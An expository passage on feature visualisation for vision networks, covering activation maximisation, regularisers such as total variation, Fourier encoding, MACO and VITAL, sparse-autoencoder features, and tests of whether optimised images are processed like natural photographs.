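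### Properties that always occur together

If two properties always appear together in the image collection, ranking the images more carefully won't show which one the direction responds to. Zhou and colleagues give examples of AlexNet neurons that people and an algorithm described differently. People called one neuron a detector of windows, and the algorithm matched it to a chequered texture. If the windows that strongly activate it are all divided into panes, the images support both descriptions. For another neuron, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk".

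A neuron can also change from one of the two candidates to the other during training. Zhou and colleagues tracked individual neurons and saw one switch from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another from roads to aeroplanes. Partway through the first change, photographs of cars on roads would score highly whether the neuron was responding to the roads or the cars.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not solve this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if the two features also keep the same relative strength, and the network adds d₁ for one and d₂ for the other, every activation vector that contains them contains a multiple of d₁ + d₂. An SAE can reconstruct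 this multiple perfectly with a single feature pointing along d₁ + d₂. Using two features would reconstruct it no better and would require two active entries instead of one, which training discourages.

Many pairs of features that usually occur together can be separated by searching a wider collection of images. For example, photographs of cars in showrooms, cars on ferry decks and empty roads would show whether a direction responds to the car, the road, or only the two together. Other pairs rarely appear apart in any photograph. Few photographs show a dog's muzzle without the rest of its head, so to find out which of the two a direction responds to, someone has to make an image that separates them.

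## Optimising an image from noise

Activation maximisation starts with random pixels and changes them to raise the image's score along the direction. If the direction responds to a dog's muzzle but not to the rest of the head, the rest of the head need not appear. However, the changes that raise the score fastest usually don't look like anything recognisable to a viewer. Researchers have found several ways to avoid these changes, and each affects how the final image looks.

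### Following the gradient

The procedure begins with an image x of random pixel values. The network computes its score s(x). Backpropagation, the calculation that adjusts a network's weights during training, then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so its gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers. The optimiser adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image,

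x ← x + η ∂s(x)/∂x

where η is the step size, and repeats the calculation for the new image. The network's weights stay fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps. The result is only a local maximum, meaning an image that no small change can improve, and quite different images may score higher.

As in retrieval, the result depends on the rule for combining scores across positions. Maximising the score at one position develops a single patch of the image, while maximising the average tends to fill the image with one pattern.

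For an output class there is a further choice. The network computes a number ℓᵢ for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^{ℓᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{ℓⱼ}

The usual argument for maximising a class's logit rather than its probability is that an image can also raise the probability by lowering the logits of other classes. If a network had only the classes "ladybird" and "bee", both with a logit of 2, each would have a probability of 0.5. Raising the ladybird logit to 5 would increase the ladybird probability to 0.95, but so would lowering the bee logit to −1. An image optimised for the probability may therefore contain evidence against bees and none for ladybirds. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising logits produces better-looking images, but leaves open the possibility that this is because the softmax is harder to optimise through.

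### Why the plain method produces speckle

With no restrictions, the procedure produces high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour alternates every few pixels, partly because small changes add up. Suppose every entry of the gradient has size 0.01, and the optimiser changes every pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising it where the gradient is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative. The score rises by about 15, but a viewer would hardly notice the change. Drawing a dog's ear would take much larger changes, coordinated across neighbouring pixels. The high-frequency patterns resemble adversarial examples, which are images with faint changes that make a network give the wrong answer.

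The network's design also contributes to the speckle. Many convolutional networks shrink the grid of positions between layers, by skipping positions or pooling several into one. Some pixels then feed into more calculations than their neighbours, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* considers this an important part of the explanation, but not all of it. It also notes that a long optimisation tends to reveal some of what the neuron detects, though the speckle still dominates.

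### Penalties on pixels

One remedy is to subtract a cost for unwanted properties of the image. Flovik maximises

s(x) − λ_L2 ‖x‖² − λ_TV TV(x)

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, TV is the total variation, and the two λs set how much each penalty counts. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ √((x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²)

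The sum runs over all positions and the three colours. In a single row of pixels, the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 5, while the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 have a total variation of only 1. The penalty is therefore large for speckle and small for a single clean edge. It is also large for fur, fine stripes and the dimples of a golf ball, because their pixel values alternate quickly too.

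Blurring the image after every step works similarly, because it acts as a penalty that grows with frequency, but it softens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter averages only neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so it keeps more of the edges.

### Random shifts, rotations and crops

Another remedy is to optimise the image so that slightly altered copies of it also score highly. Before each step, the optimiser applies a random transformation τ, such as a shift or a small rotation, and computes the gradient of the transformed image's score. Over many steps, this approximates maximising the average score over transformations, E_τ[s(τ(x))].

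A checkerboard of single pixels shows why this helps. Shifting it by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so the shifted pattern is likely to lower the score wherever the original raised it, and over many random shifts the two effects roughly cancel. A dog's ear looks almost the same after a one-pixel shift, so its effect on the score doesn't cancel in this way. Large transformations make the method unsuitable for directions that depend on exact position or orientation. For example, if the optimiser kept rotating the image by up to 30 degrees, it would give a misleading picture of a neuron that responds only to lines at 45 degrees.

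### Encoding the image as waves

The Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, with one coefficient for each wave, and its inverse F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into pixels. Instead of changing pixels, the optimiser can change the coefficients c and compute the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ c)

The weights w shrink the high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. If w is 1 for the lowest frequency and 1/100 for a frequency a hundred times as high, the same gradient moves the high-frequency part of the image 10,000 times less, because w is applied both when the image is computed from c and when the gradient is passed back to c. Adam, a common optimiser that evens out step sizes, roughly removes the factor of 100 that comes from passing the gradient back.

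The weights are essential because without them the Fourier transform only rotates the space of images, and plain gradient ascent takes the same path as it would with pixels, apart from the overall step size. Zhu and Cangelosi, however, print the algorithm without the weights and credit the Fourier encoding itself with suppressing high frequencies.

Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and encodes colour in three uncorrelated components. Its full recipe is a reasonable default for InceptionV1:

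1. Start with random coefficients c.
2. Compute the image from c and convert its colours to red, green and blue.
3. Pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the padding.
4. Compute the score of the transformed image and the gradient with respect to c.
5. Update c using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.
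6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the total reaches 2,560 updates, then show the image without the transformations.

The encoding can still produce any image, and the same images are still maxima, so in principle it changes only the path the optimiser takes. In practice it also seems to affect which maximum the optimiser reaches. When Olah and his co-authors switched off all the other remedies, the encoding still appeared to reduce the speckle.

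### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

This recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the Fourier encoding with a vision transformer to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, these images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Images made with older networks such as VGG didn't have this excess.

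Their method, MACO, takes away the optimiser's control over how strong each frequency is. A Fourier coefficient is a complex number with a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes r at its average over a set of natural images D and optimises only the phase:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = E_{x∼D}|F(x)|

Fixing the magnitude is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Phase determines, for instance, where the crests of many waves line up to form an edge. Fixing the magnitude also halves the number of values to optimise and leaves no penalty weights to tune. Fel and colleagues run 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0. They transform the image by adding random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value and taking random crops that cover about a quarter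 of the image on average.

They compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and with direct optimisation of pixels, using 500 images per method, each for a different output class. The first measure in the table is the distance between a synthesised image and real images of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The second, FID, compares the synthesised images as a group with real ones. The third is how often other classifiers gave the intended label, shown as the range across six classifiers.

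| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Accuracy of other classifiers | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| | Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

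MACO did better throughout, though only slightly on FID. The measures assess how closely the images resemble photographs, not how well they show what drives the score. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise from MACO on FlexiViT, the images became less realistic by the first two measures, but the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7.

The MACO paper reports a study with 174 participants that tested whether the images help people predict what activates an output. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one that would activate a given output more strongly. With MACO images, the odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times as high as with no images. The Fourier images gave no significant improvement. All the outputs were classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so a participant who recognised the class could rely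 on already knowing what it looks like. The result may not hold for directions in earlier layers, which often have no familiar name.

Fixing the magnitudes also rules out some images. A sheet of regular stripes has its energy at only a few frequencies, so MACO can't produce one, even for a direction that responds to exactly that pattern. And if the pattern that raises the score doesn't use all the required energy, the rest appears as clutter. Fel and colleagues hide much of the clutter with a transparency mask, which averages the size of the gradient at each pixel over the run and fades out the pixels where the average was small. The mask made no significant difference to participants' accuracy.

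The crops probably also encourage repetition, because an image full of golf balls scores well on every crop, while an image with one ball in the corner scores badly whenever the crop misses it. Several balls in a MACO image are therefore weak evidence that the direction responds to groups of balls.

### VITAL: matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses repetition by optimising a new image until its activations have the same distribution as those of chosen reference images, instead of maximising the score. For an output class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a neuron in an earlier layer, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

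The matching is done separately for each channel, in several layers. Suppose a channel has activations 5, 1, 9 and 8 at the four positions of the new image, and the references' activations, sorted and averaged, are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The highest activation in the new image gets the target 6, the next highest gets 1, and the other two get 0, so the targets in the original order are 0, 0, 6 and 1. The optimiser then reduces the squared difference between activations and targets. If the references contain a pattern in one place and the new image contains it in three, the extra copies now add to this difference.

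Reference images also share backgrounds, so matching all their activations would copy the grass behind the dogs. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation in earlier layers by its relevance to the neuron under study, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation. To extend the method to any direction v, they find the position where the activation vector has the highest cosine similarity with v and start the backward pass there, using the entries of v as the relevance.

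VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from the other methods. For ResNet50, CLIP gave the intended label to 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 7% of those made with the Fourier recipe, compared with 69% of real photographs. In a user study, 58 participants scored how well class images matched a word and how well images for inner neurons matched real patches, and VITAL received far more high scores than the other methods. When participants described an image in their own words, the median similarity between the description and the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the others.

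The scores for inner neurons are less informative than they seem, because participants judged how closely an image resembled patches that strongly activate the neuron, and VITAL optimises for that resemblance. In a second study, 42 participants predicted the network's response to partly covered photographs. For inner neurons they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier recipe. No group did the task without optimised images, so it is hard to tell how much any of the methods helped. Fel and colleagues had used a similar test in a pilot study and found that people without such images were right 83% of the time, so they made their main test harder.

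The two papers also report conflicting results for MACO. In tests by Fel and colleagues on ResNetV2, other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO images. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 29% of the MACO images made for it. The networks and image sizes differed, so comparisons between methods seem to depend a lot on the set-up.

VITAL produces clear images but loses an advantage of optimisation, which is that it doesn't depend on a collection of images. VITAL's images summarise the references, so they reflect the gaps in that collection and at least some of its coincidences. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 67% to 47%, though ResNet50 still recognised nearly all of them. The method also loses local detail and has trouble with complicated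 scenes such as ambulances.

They also found that activation maximisation often produces images that activate a neuron less than its top photographs do. For 90 inner neurons of ResNet50, they compared synthesised images with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. MACO images had the higher activation in only about 26% of comparisons, and Fourier images in 31%. Images from VITAL, which doesn't maximise the activation, had the higher activation in 56%. Under strong restrictions, an image described as maximally activating may therefore score below photographs that retrieval would have found, which is a good reason to report its score next to theirs.

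### Getting more than one facet

Optimisation usually gives a single picture, even if the direction responds to several kinds of image. Running it again from new random noise rarely reveals the other kinds. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* cites an early finding by Erhan and colleagues that different random starts usually led to the same image.

One solution is to optimise several images together and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* summarises each image a by its Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons i and j is active at the same positions:

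G_{i,j} = Σ_{positions} fᵢ fⱼ

It then adds a diversity term to the objective, namely the negative cosine similarity between the Gram matrices, summed over all pairs of images:

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here vec flattens a matrix into one long list. In InceptionV1, a single optimised image suggested that one neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur was a better description. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly fitted this description, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, the term rewards any difference between images, whether or not it matters to the direction, so it can add unrelated details such as eyes. It may also mix kinds of object that a person would keep separate, such as footballs and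 golf balls.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* takes the facets from photographs instead. For an output class of AlexNet, the steps are:

1. Record an activation vector of 4,096 numbers from a late layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training images in the class.
2. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with principal components, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
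3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

Averaging 15 images worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. The blurred average sets the colours and rough layout, and the optimiser adds the detail. For "bell pepper" this gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and for "movie theater" one picture showed rows of seats and another a lit façade. Some of the "grocery store" pictures showed rows of fruit. The network ranked "grocery store" second for two of these, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other.

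An optimised image may look green because the starting image was green, rather than because green raises the score. One can check this by comparing the score before and after optimisation, and by repeating the optimisation from the average of an unrelated cluster.

The same paper describes a way to reduce repeated fragments. In an image for "ostrich", each optimisation step strengthens the ostrich already there and starts new ones elsewhere. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune first produce a blurry object in the middle of the image, then update the central pixels more often than the edges. This usually leaves fewer copies, but it also makes the image centre on one object, whatever the direction responds to.

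VITAL can also separate facets by clustering a neuron's top patches and using each cluster as its own set of references. For one channel of ResNet50, this gave one picture of a mattress and another of a racing car. As with retrieval, clustering only the top patches misses facets that the neuron responds to more weakly.

### Optimising sparse autoencoder features

To optimise an image for an SAE feature, the gradient has to pass through the SAE's encoder as well as the network. Flovik did this for the golf-ball feature in ResNet-18, using the penalties above along with random shifts, scaling and rotation. Round shapes appeared in the noise first, and the final image showed objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball.

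This is an easy case because the feature was the dominant one for its class in a network with only ten classes, so optimising the "golf ball" output might have given a similar picture. The tower feature, which was active for both churches and petrol pumps, would be a harder test. A plain column in the optimised image would support Flovik's interpretation better than a mixture of steeples and pump handles.

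Flovik's encoder has no function that sets values to zero, which makes the optimisation simpler. In an SAE with ReLU or TopK, random noise will often leave the feature at exactly zero. Small changes to the pixels then don't affect the feature, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Maximising the encoder's value before the ReLU or TopK is applied avoids the problem.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied optimisation to SAE features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many steps from a compressed version of the image called the latent. They optimised the latent for each feature separately at up to three time steps at which the feature was often among the 20 most active. Because the decoder that turns latents into pictures works badly on unusual values, they penalised latent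 values u beyond ±3 with mean(ReLU(|u| − 3)²).

Starting from noise failed for all six raw channels and all six SAE features tested. The optimisation therefore started from a picture that the model generated while the feature's decoder direction was added to the layer's activations. This weakens the evidence, because a recognisable object in the result might come from the starting picture and not from the optimisation.

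For two features, the starting pictures are unlikely to explain what appeared in the optimised images. The optimised images for feature 9984 showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every time step tested and from different starts. The training images that activated it most shared a diagonal composition but no common object. The starting pictures were mostly uniform grey and beige, with no consistent diagonals. Feature 10331 also had mostly uniform starting pictures, but its optimised images showed human figures at two of three time steps, which matched its training images. At the third time step, the optimised image was plain and close to the starting picture, with an activation of 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best time step.

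The images for feature 14 are harder to interpret. With weak restrictions, they showed a muddy texture resembling a crowd. With stronger transformations and an extra penalty on the latent's average and spread, they showed cables, which also appeared in the feature's training images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the restrictions helped the optimiser escape a poor local maximum. That may be right, but if a researcher chooses settings because the resulting image looks meaningful, the image's agreement with the training images is no longer an independent check.

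Optimising raw channels in the same layer gave less coherent results. Channel 25 produced eyes, noses, paws and fur, and its top training images were dogs, cats and bears. The study treats this as a mixture of concepts, but a channel that responds to animals in general might produce similar images. Channel 1214 gave butterfly shapes at one time step and noise that varied with the starting point at two others, even though its peak activation of 11.7 was far above its usual range of 2.5 to 3.5. Optimisation can therefore reach a high activation without producing an image that a viewer can interpret. The researchers judged all the images by eye and did not measure a success rate, so it is unclear how typical these features are.

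### What an optimised image is evidence for

Optimisation can often separate properties that always occur together in a collection, such as cars and roads, because it adds a road only if the road's pixels raise the score. They did for the "car" CAV described earlier, so a road appeared. Optimisation also helped with the feature for diagonal compositions. The property that its training images shared was hard to spot among their different subjects, and optimisation showed that property on its own.

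This advantage shrinks as the restrictions get stronger. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unrestricted optimisation, through penalties, transformations and learned models of photographs, to retrieval. Images become more realistic towards the retrieval end, but they can again include properties that merely accompany what causes the response. VITAL and methods that optimise the input to an image generator are near that end.

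An optimised image of a muzzle without a head shows at most that a muzzle is enough for a high score. The rest of the head may also raise the score, in a facet that the optimiser didn't reach. The image also doesn't show what produces weak or moderate scores, which retrieval covers well. If the image scores far above any photograph, the network may not process it in the normal way.

To find out which parts of a picture come from the restrictions, a researcher can optimise images for several random directions in the same layer with the same settings. Colours, eyes or repeated swirls that appear in all of these images probably come from the method or the layer as a whole. The researcher can also repeat the optimisation with a different kind of restriction, such as total variation instead of MACO's fixed magnitudes, and rely mainly on what appears both times.

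## Whether optimised images are processed like natural ones

An optimised image may score highly even if the network processes it differently from a photograph. For example, the "cat" output might rise for photographs because earlier layers respond to ears, whiskers and paws, but rise for an optimised image because they respond to faint speckle. The optimised image would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats. To check for this, researchers compare the activations that optimised images and photographs produce in the earlier layers.

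### Comparing activations layer by layer

Path similarity is the strength of the correlation between two images' activations at the layers before the one under study. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used it as a sanity check on activation maximisation. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten optimised images for each class output of InceptionV1, with the method from *Feature Visualization*. At each layer they computed three average correlations:

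- r_same, between photographs of the same class
- r_diff, between photographs of different classes
- r_opt, between optimised images and photographs of the same class

They then put r_opt on a scale set by the other two:

scaled similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

If r_same is 0.30, r_diff is 0.20 and r_opt is 0.22, the scaled similarity is 0.2. On this scale, 1 means an optimised image of a cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

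The correlation was Spearman's, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues left out photographs that the network misclassified. They estimated that comparing all possible pairs would take about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample.

The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Some rise there is unsurprising because those layers feed almost directly into the output that the optimiser was raising. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation, their term for activation maximisation, does not explain how networks process natural images.

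They also checked whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, by recomputing the two photograph baselines with NINCO, a collection that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same class were much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. But the two comparisons aren't fully parallel, because the control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, while the original test compares optimised images with familiar photographs.

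### How to read a low value

Some of the gap may be harmless. Photographs of aeroplanes usually contain sky. Optimisation can leave the sky out, which is one of its advantages, but this lowers path similarity. A perfect explanatory image might therefore score well below 1. A value near 0 in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, because those layers respond to parts of objects, and parts such as wings should appear in both the photographs and the optimised image.

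Differences in layout could also lower the correlation, which is computed over every neuron at every position (802,816 values in the largest layer). An optimised image with beaks scattered across it might activate the same channels as photographs of birds, but in different places. Averaging each channel over positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

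The scale is least reliable where the two baselines are close together. If r_same is 0.22 and r_diff is 0.20, a change of 0.01 in r_opt moves the scaled similarity by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in low-level features, so the middle and later layers are the relevant ones.

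The experiment tested class outputs because the right photographs for comparison are known in advance. The "cat" output, for example, should respond to cats. For a neuron in a middle layer, researchers would first have to decide which photographs represent it, and a polysemantic neuron might need several sets. The results therefore provide little evidence about hidden neurons, CAVs or SAE features, which are the directions people most need help interpreting.

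### Why passing the check is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an image. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a neuron responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow in a meadow would activate the earlier layers much as the photographs do, so it would pass the check, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects cows.

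The top images from retrieval pass this check almost automatically because they are natural photographs, but they can still mislead a viewer in all the ways described earlier. The check can detect when the network processes a high-scoring image differently from natural images, but it can't determine which part of a natural-looking image causes the high score.

Similar activations also don't prove that the network's output depends on them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies a related comparison to heatmap methods, measuring how much an altered image's activations differ from the original's at each layer. It treats this difference as evidence only about the geometry of the activations, and uses a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on them.

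### Newer networks and methods

The original experiment used ten classes, one network and one method of making images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats it using Pearson correlations averaged over all layers. It again finds low similarity for images optimised from noise, but high similarity for altered photographs.

More recent work offers indirect evidence about other networks. Görgün and colleagues tested a modest requirement, that a network should assign a class image to the intended class, on five networks, including the convolutional networks DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. Depending on the network, between 9% and 66% of MACO images received the intended label, as did between 16% and 60% of images made with the Fourier recipe. Images can fail this test because the optimiser can raise another class's logit above that of the intended class while raising both.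 VITAL's images received the intended label at least 99.8% of the time on four of the networks and 90% on the fifth.

Görgün and colleagues also used t-SNE to map the activations in the layer before the output for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the Fourier images all fell together at one point, far from any photograph. This suggests that their activations differ from those of photographs even at the end of the network. Distances on the map are only a rough guide, because t-SNE reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

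DeepInversion, an older method that also uses activation statistics, produced images that fell into the correct clusters, but it was hard to see a dog in them. A network can therefore process an image much as it processes photographs even when the image is of little use to a person.

VITAL's path similarity would have to be measured. It might be high because VITAL matches the activations of real images, but VITAL doesn't match where in the image they occur, so a correlation computed position by position could still be low.

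Even generated images that look realistic can activate hidden neurons differently from photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compares scene photographs with Stable Diffusion images in InceptionV3, and repeats the comparison with another dataset, network and generator. In the follow-up analyses, it classes between 8 of 25 and 37 of 64 neurons as suppressed. The study doesn't measure the differences on the scale used by Geirhos and colleagues, so they could be much smaller than those for images optimised from noise.

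### Two functions with the same highest and lowest points

Better optimisation might increase path similarity, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that a deeper problem would remain, because even the images with the highest and lowest possible scores wouldn't determine the score of any other image.

To see why, take a blank picture and gradually blend in a picture of fur, so that x runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (all fur). Here are the scores of two invented neurons, A and B, with an asterisk where they coincide:

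```
score
1.00 |                B   B   B   B   *
0.75 |            B               A
0.50 |        B               A
0.25 |    B               A
0.00 |*   A   A   A   A
     +----------------------------------
      0               0.5             1
                 amount of fur
```

Both neurons score 0 for the blank picture and 1 for the full picture of fur, so the two extreme images could be identical for A and B. At x = 0.5, however, A has its lowest score and B its highest. The example doesn't depend on the flat stretches, because tilting them very slightly would make the blank and full pictures the only extremes and barely change the other scores.

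Someone who has seen only the extreme images and their scores has to make the same guess for both neurons at x = 0.5, so the guess will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Guessing 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, but someone could make that guess from the two extreme scores without seeing the images.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Let f be a function from images to scores, and let someone use any rule they like to turn its extreme images and scores into predictions. For several classes of function, there is always another function f′ in the same class with the same extremes, for which

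max over x of |f′(x) − prediction(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

The theorem and its extensions cover successively stronger assumptions about the function:

| What is known about the function | Can its values be predicted, even roughly? | Can one tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
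| It is made of straight pieces, or never changes direction, or is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule is guaranteed to work, though some functions in these classes are still predictable. For convex functions, the unavoidable error in the theorem is a quarter of the range instead of half.

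The entry for weighted sums of several inputs is the most surprising, because such functions are so simple. For an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, one score might equal the first pixel's value and another might equal 1 minus the second's. Both scores are lowest for the image (0, 1) and highest for (1, 0), but they differ for (1, 1), where the first is 1 and the second is 0.

### What the theorem means for trained networks

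The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary functions, but optimised images may still be informative about the networks people train.

The proof concerns the worst error over all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. A rule that predicts well for photographs but badly for static would therefore count as a failure. The second function f′ also need not be one that a network would learn from photographs. To cover trained networks, the proof constructs training data for which f′ is the best fit, but these data are spread evenly over all possible inputs.

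Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case. Because the functions in their proofs are simple, they see no obvious reason why training couldn't produce them, but they leave open how often it does. In experiments, people who have seen optimised images predict responses to photographs better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, but suggests that the functions in trained networks are often among the more predictable ones.

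Practical optimisation also uses more information than the theorem allows for. For example, if the function is a weighted sum of pixel values, a penalty on the size of those values makes the optimal image proportional to the weights, so the image reveals the function. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a penalty could make prediction reliable in this case. There is no comparable result for deep networks.

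They also tested whether simpler neurons are easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from strongly activating photographs, optimised them further, and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have better interpretability scores from an earlier experiment with people (Spearman's r = −0.36). The correlation was weaker when they included all 512 steps, and another measure of straightness showed no relationship with the scores (r = 0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

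The argument also applies to retrieval. A and B could have the same top ten photographs and still differ on everything else. An image from the middle of the range would reveal the difference, which is another reason to sample photographs at all levels of the score.

A network from an untrusted source poses a further risk, because someone who can edit a network can change its optimised images while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

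### Images that score higher than photographs

An optimised image can score well above natural images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives a recent example from a brain encoder, a network that predicts brain activity from what a person sees or hears. The encoder, from Meta, uses the activations of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video, to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface.

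They optimised images for seven brain regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. The objective was the average predicted activity in the region, minus the average elsewhere, minus a small penalty on the strength of the image's frequencies. They subtracted activity elsewhere because images optimised for one region alone tended to activate many others. Each run started from noise and took 3,000 steps. The predictions for the face area were:

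| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image's value is about four times the photograph's. This ratio depends on where zero lies, which here is roughly the average level of activity. If we measure from the value for noise instead, the ratio is about 3.6.

The comparison used one photograph, which Bladon and Bent converted to greyscale and repeated to make a motionless video clip. Another portrait, or a real video of a face, might score much higher. The result therefore shows that the optimised image scores higher than this photograph, but not that it scores higher than every natural image. A comparison with the highest-scoring images from a large collection would settle that.

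Results for ordinary vision networks vary. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images activated units in a layer of ResNet-50 far more than any photograph did. The gap was smaller in a version trained to resist adversarial examples, and a photograph scored slightly higher for some units. When Görgün and colleagues tested ResNet-50, images optimised with the MACO and Fourier methods usually scored lower than the top photographs. The results probably differ partly because the methods restrict the optimised images to different degrees.

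### What an unnaturally high score can show

An image with such a score does show that its contents are enough to produce the score. All five runs for the face area produced features such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines. Bladon and Bent used no image generator that could have supplied the faces, so this structure must come from the encoder and V-JEPA 2. The published set looks slightly better than the original five images, because Bladon and Bent replaced one of them with the clearest face their method had produced.

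An optimised image doesn't show how much each feature in it contributes to the score. Suppose the score equals a + 3t, where a measures face parts and t measures a fine texture. In photographs, a ranges from 0 to 1, but t never exceeds 0.02. The texture adds at most 0.06 to any photograph's score, so almost all the differences between photographs come from face parts. An optimiser can raise both a and t to 1, giving a score of 4, and three quarters of that comes from the texture. A viewer would see a face covered in texture and could easily misjudge how much either contributes.

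Something like this may have happened when Bladon and Bent allowed colour. The image gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture, which they regard as adversarial, over a still recognisable face. It scored 0.343, barely above the greyscale image's 0.339, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the texture contributed. Blurring the texture and recomputing the score would give a rough estimate.

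Higher-scoring images are also not necessarily clearer. The highest-scoring image for the face area was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs, but this favours whatever the viewer expects to see. For a region that responds to scenes and buildings, all the runs produced mostly straight, parallel lines, and someone who didn't already know the region's role would be unlikely to guess it from them.

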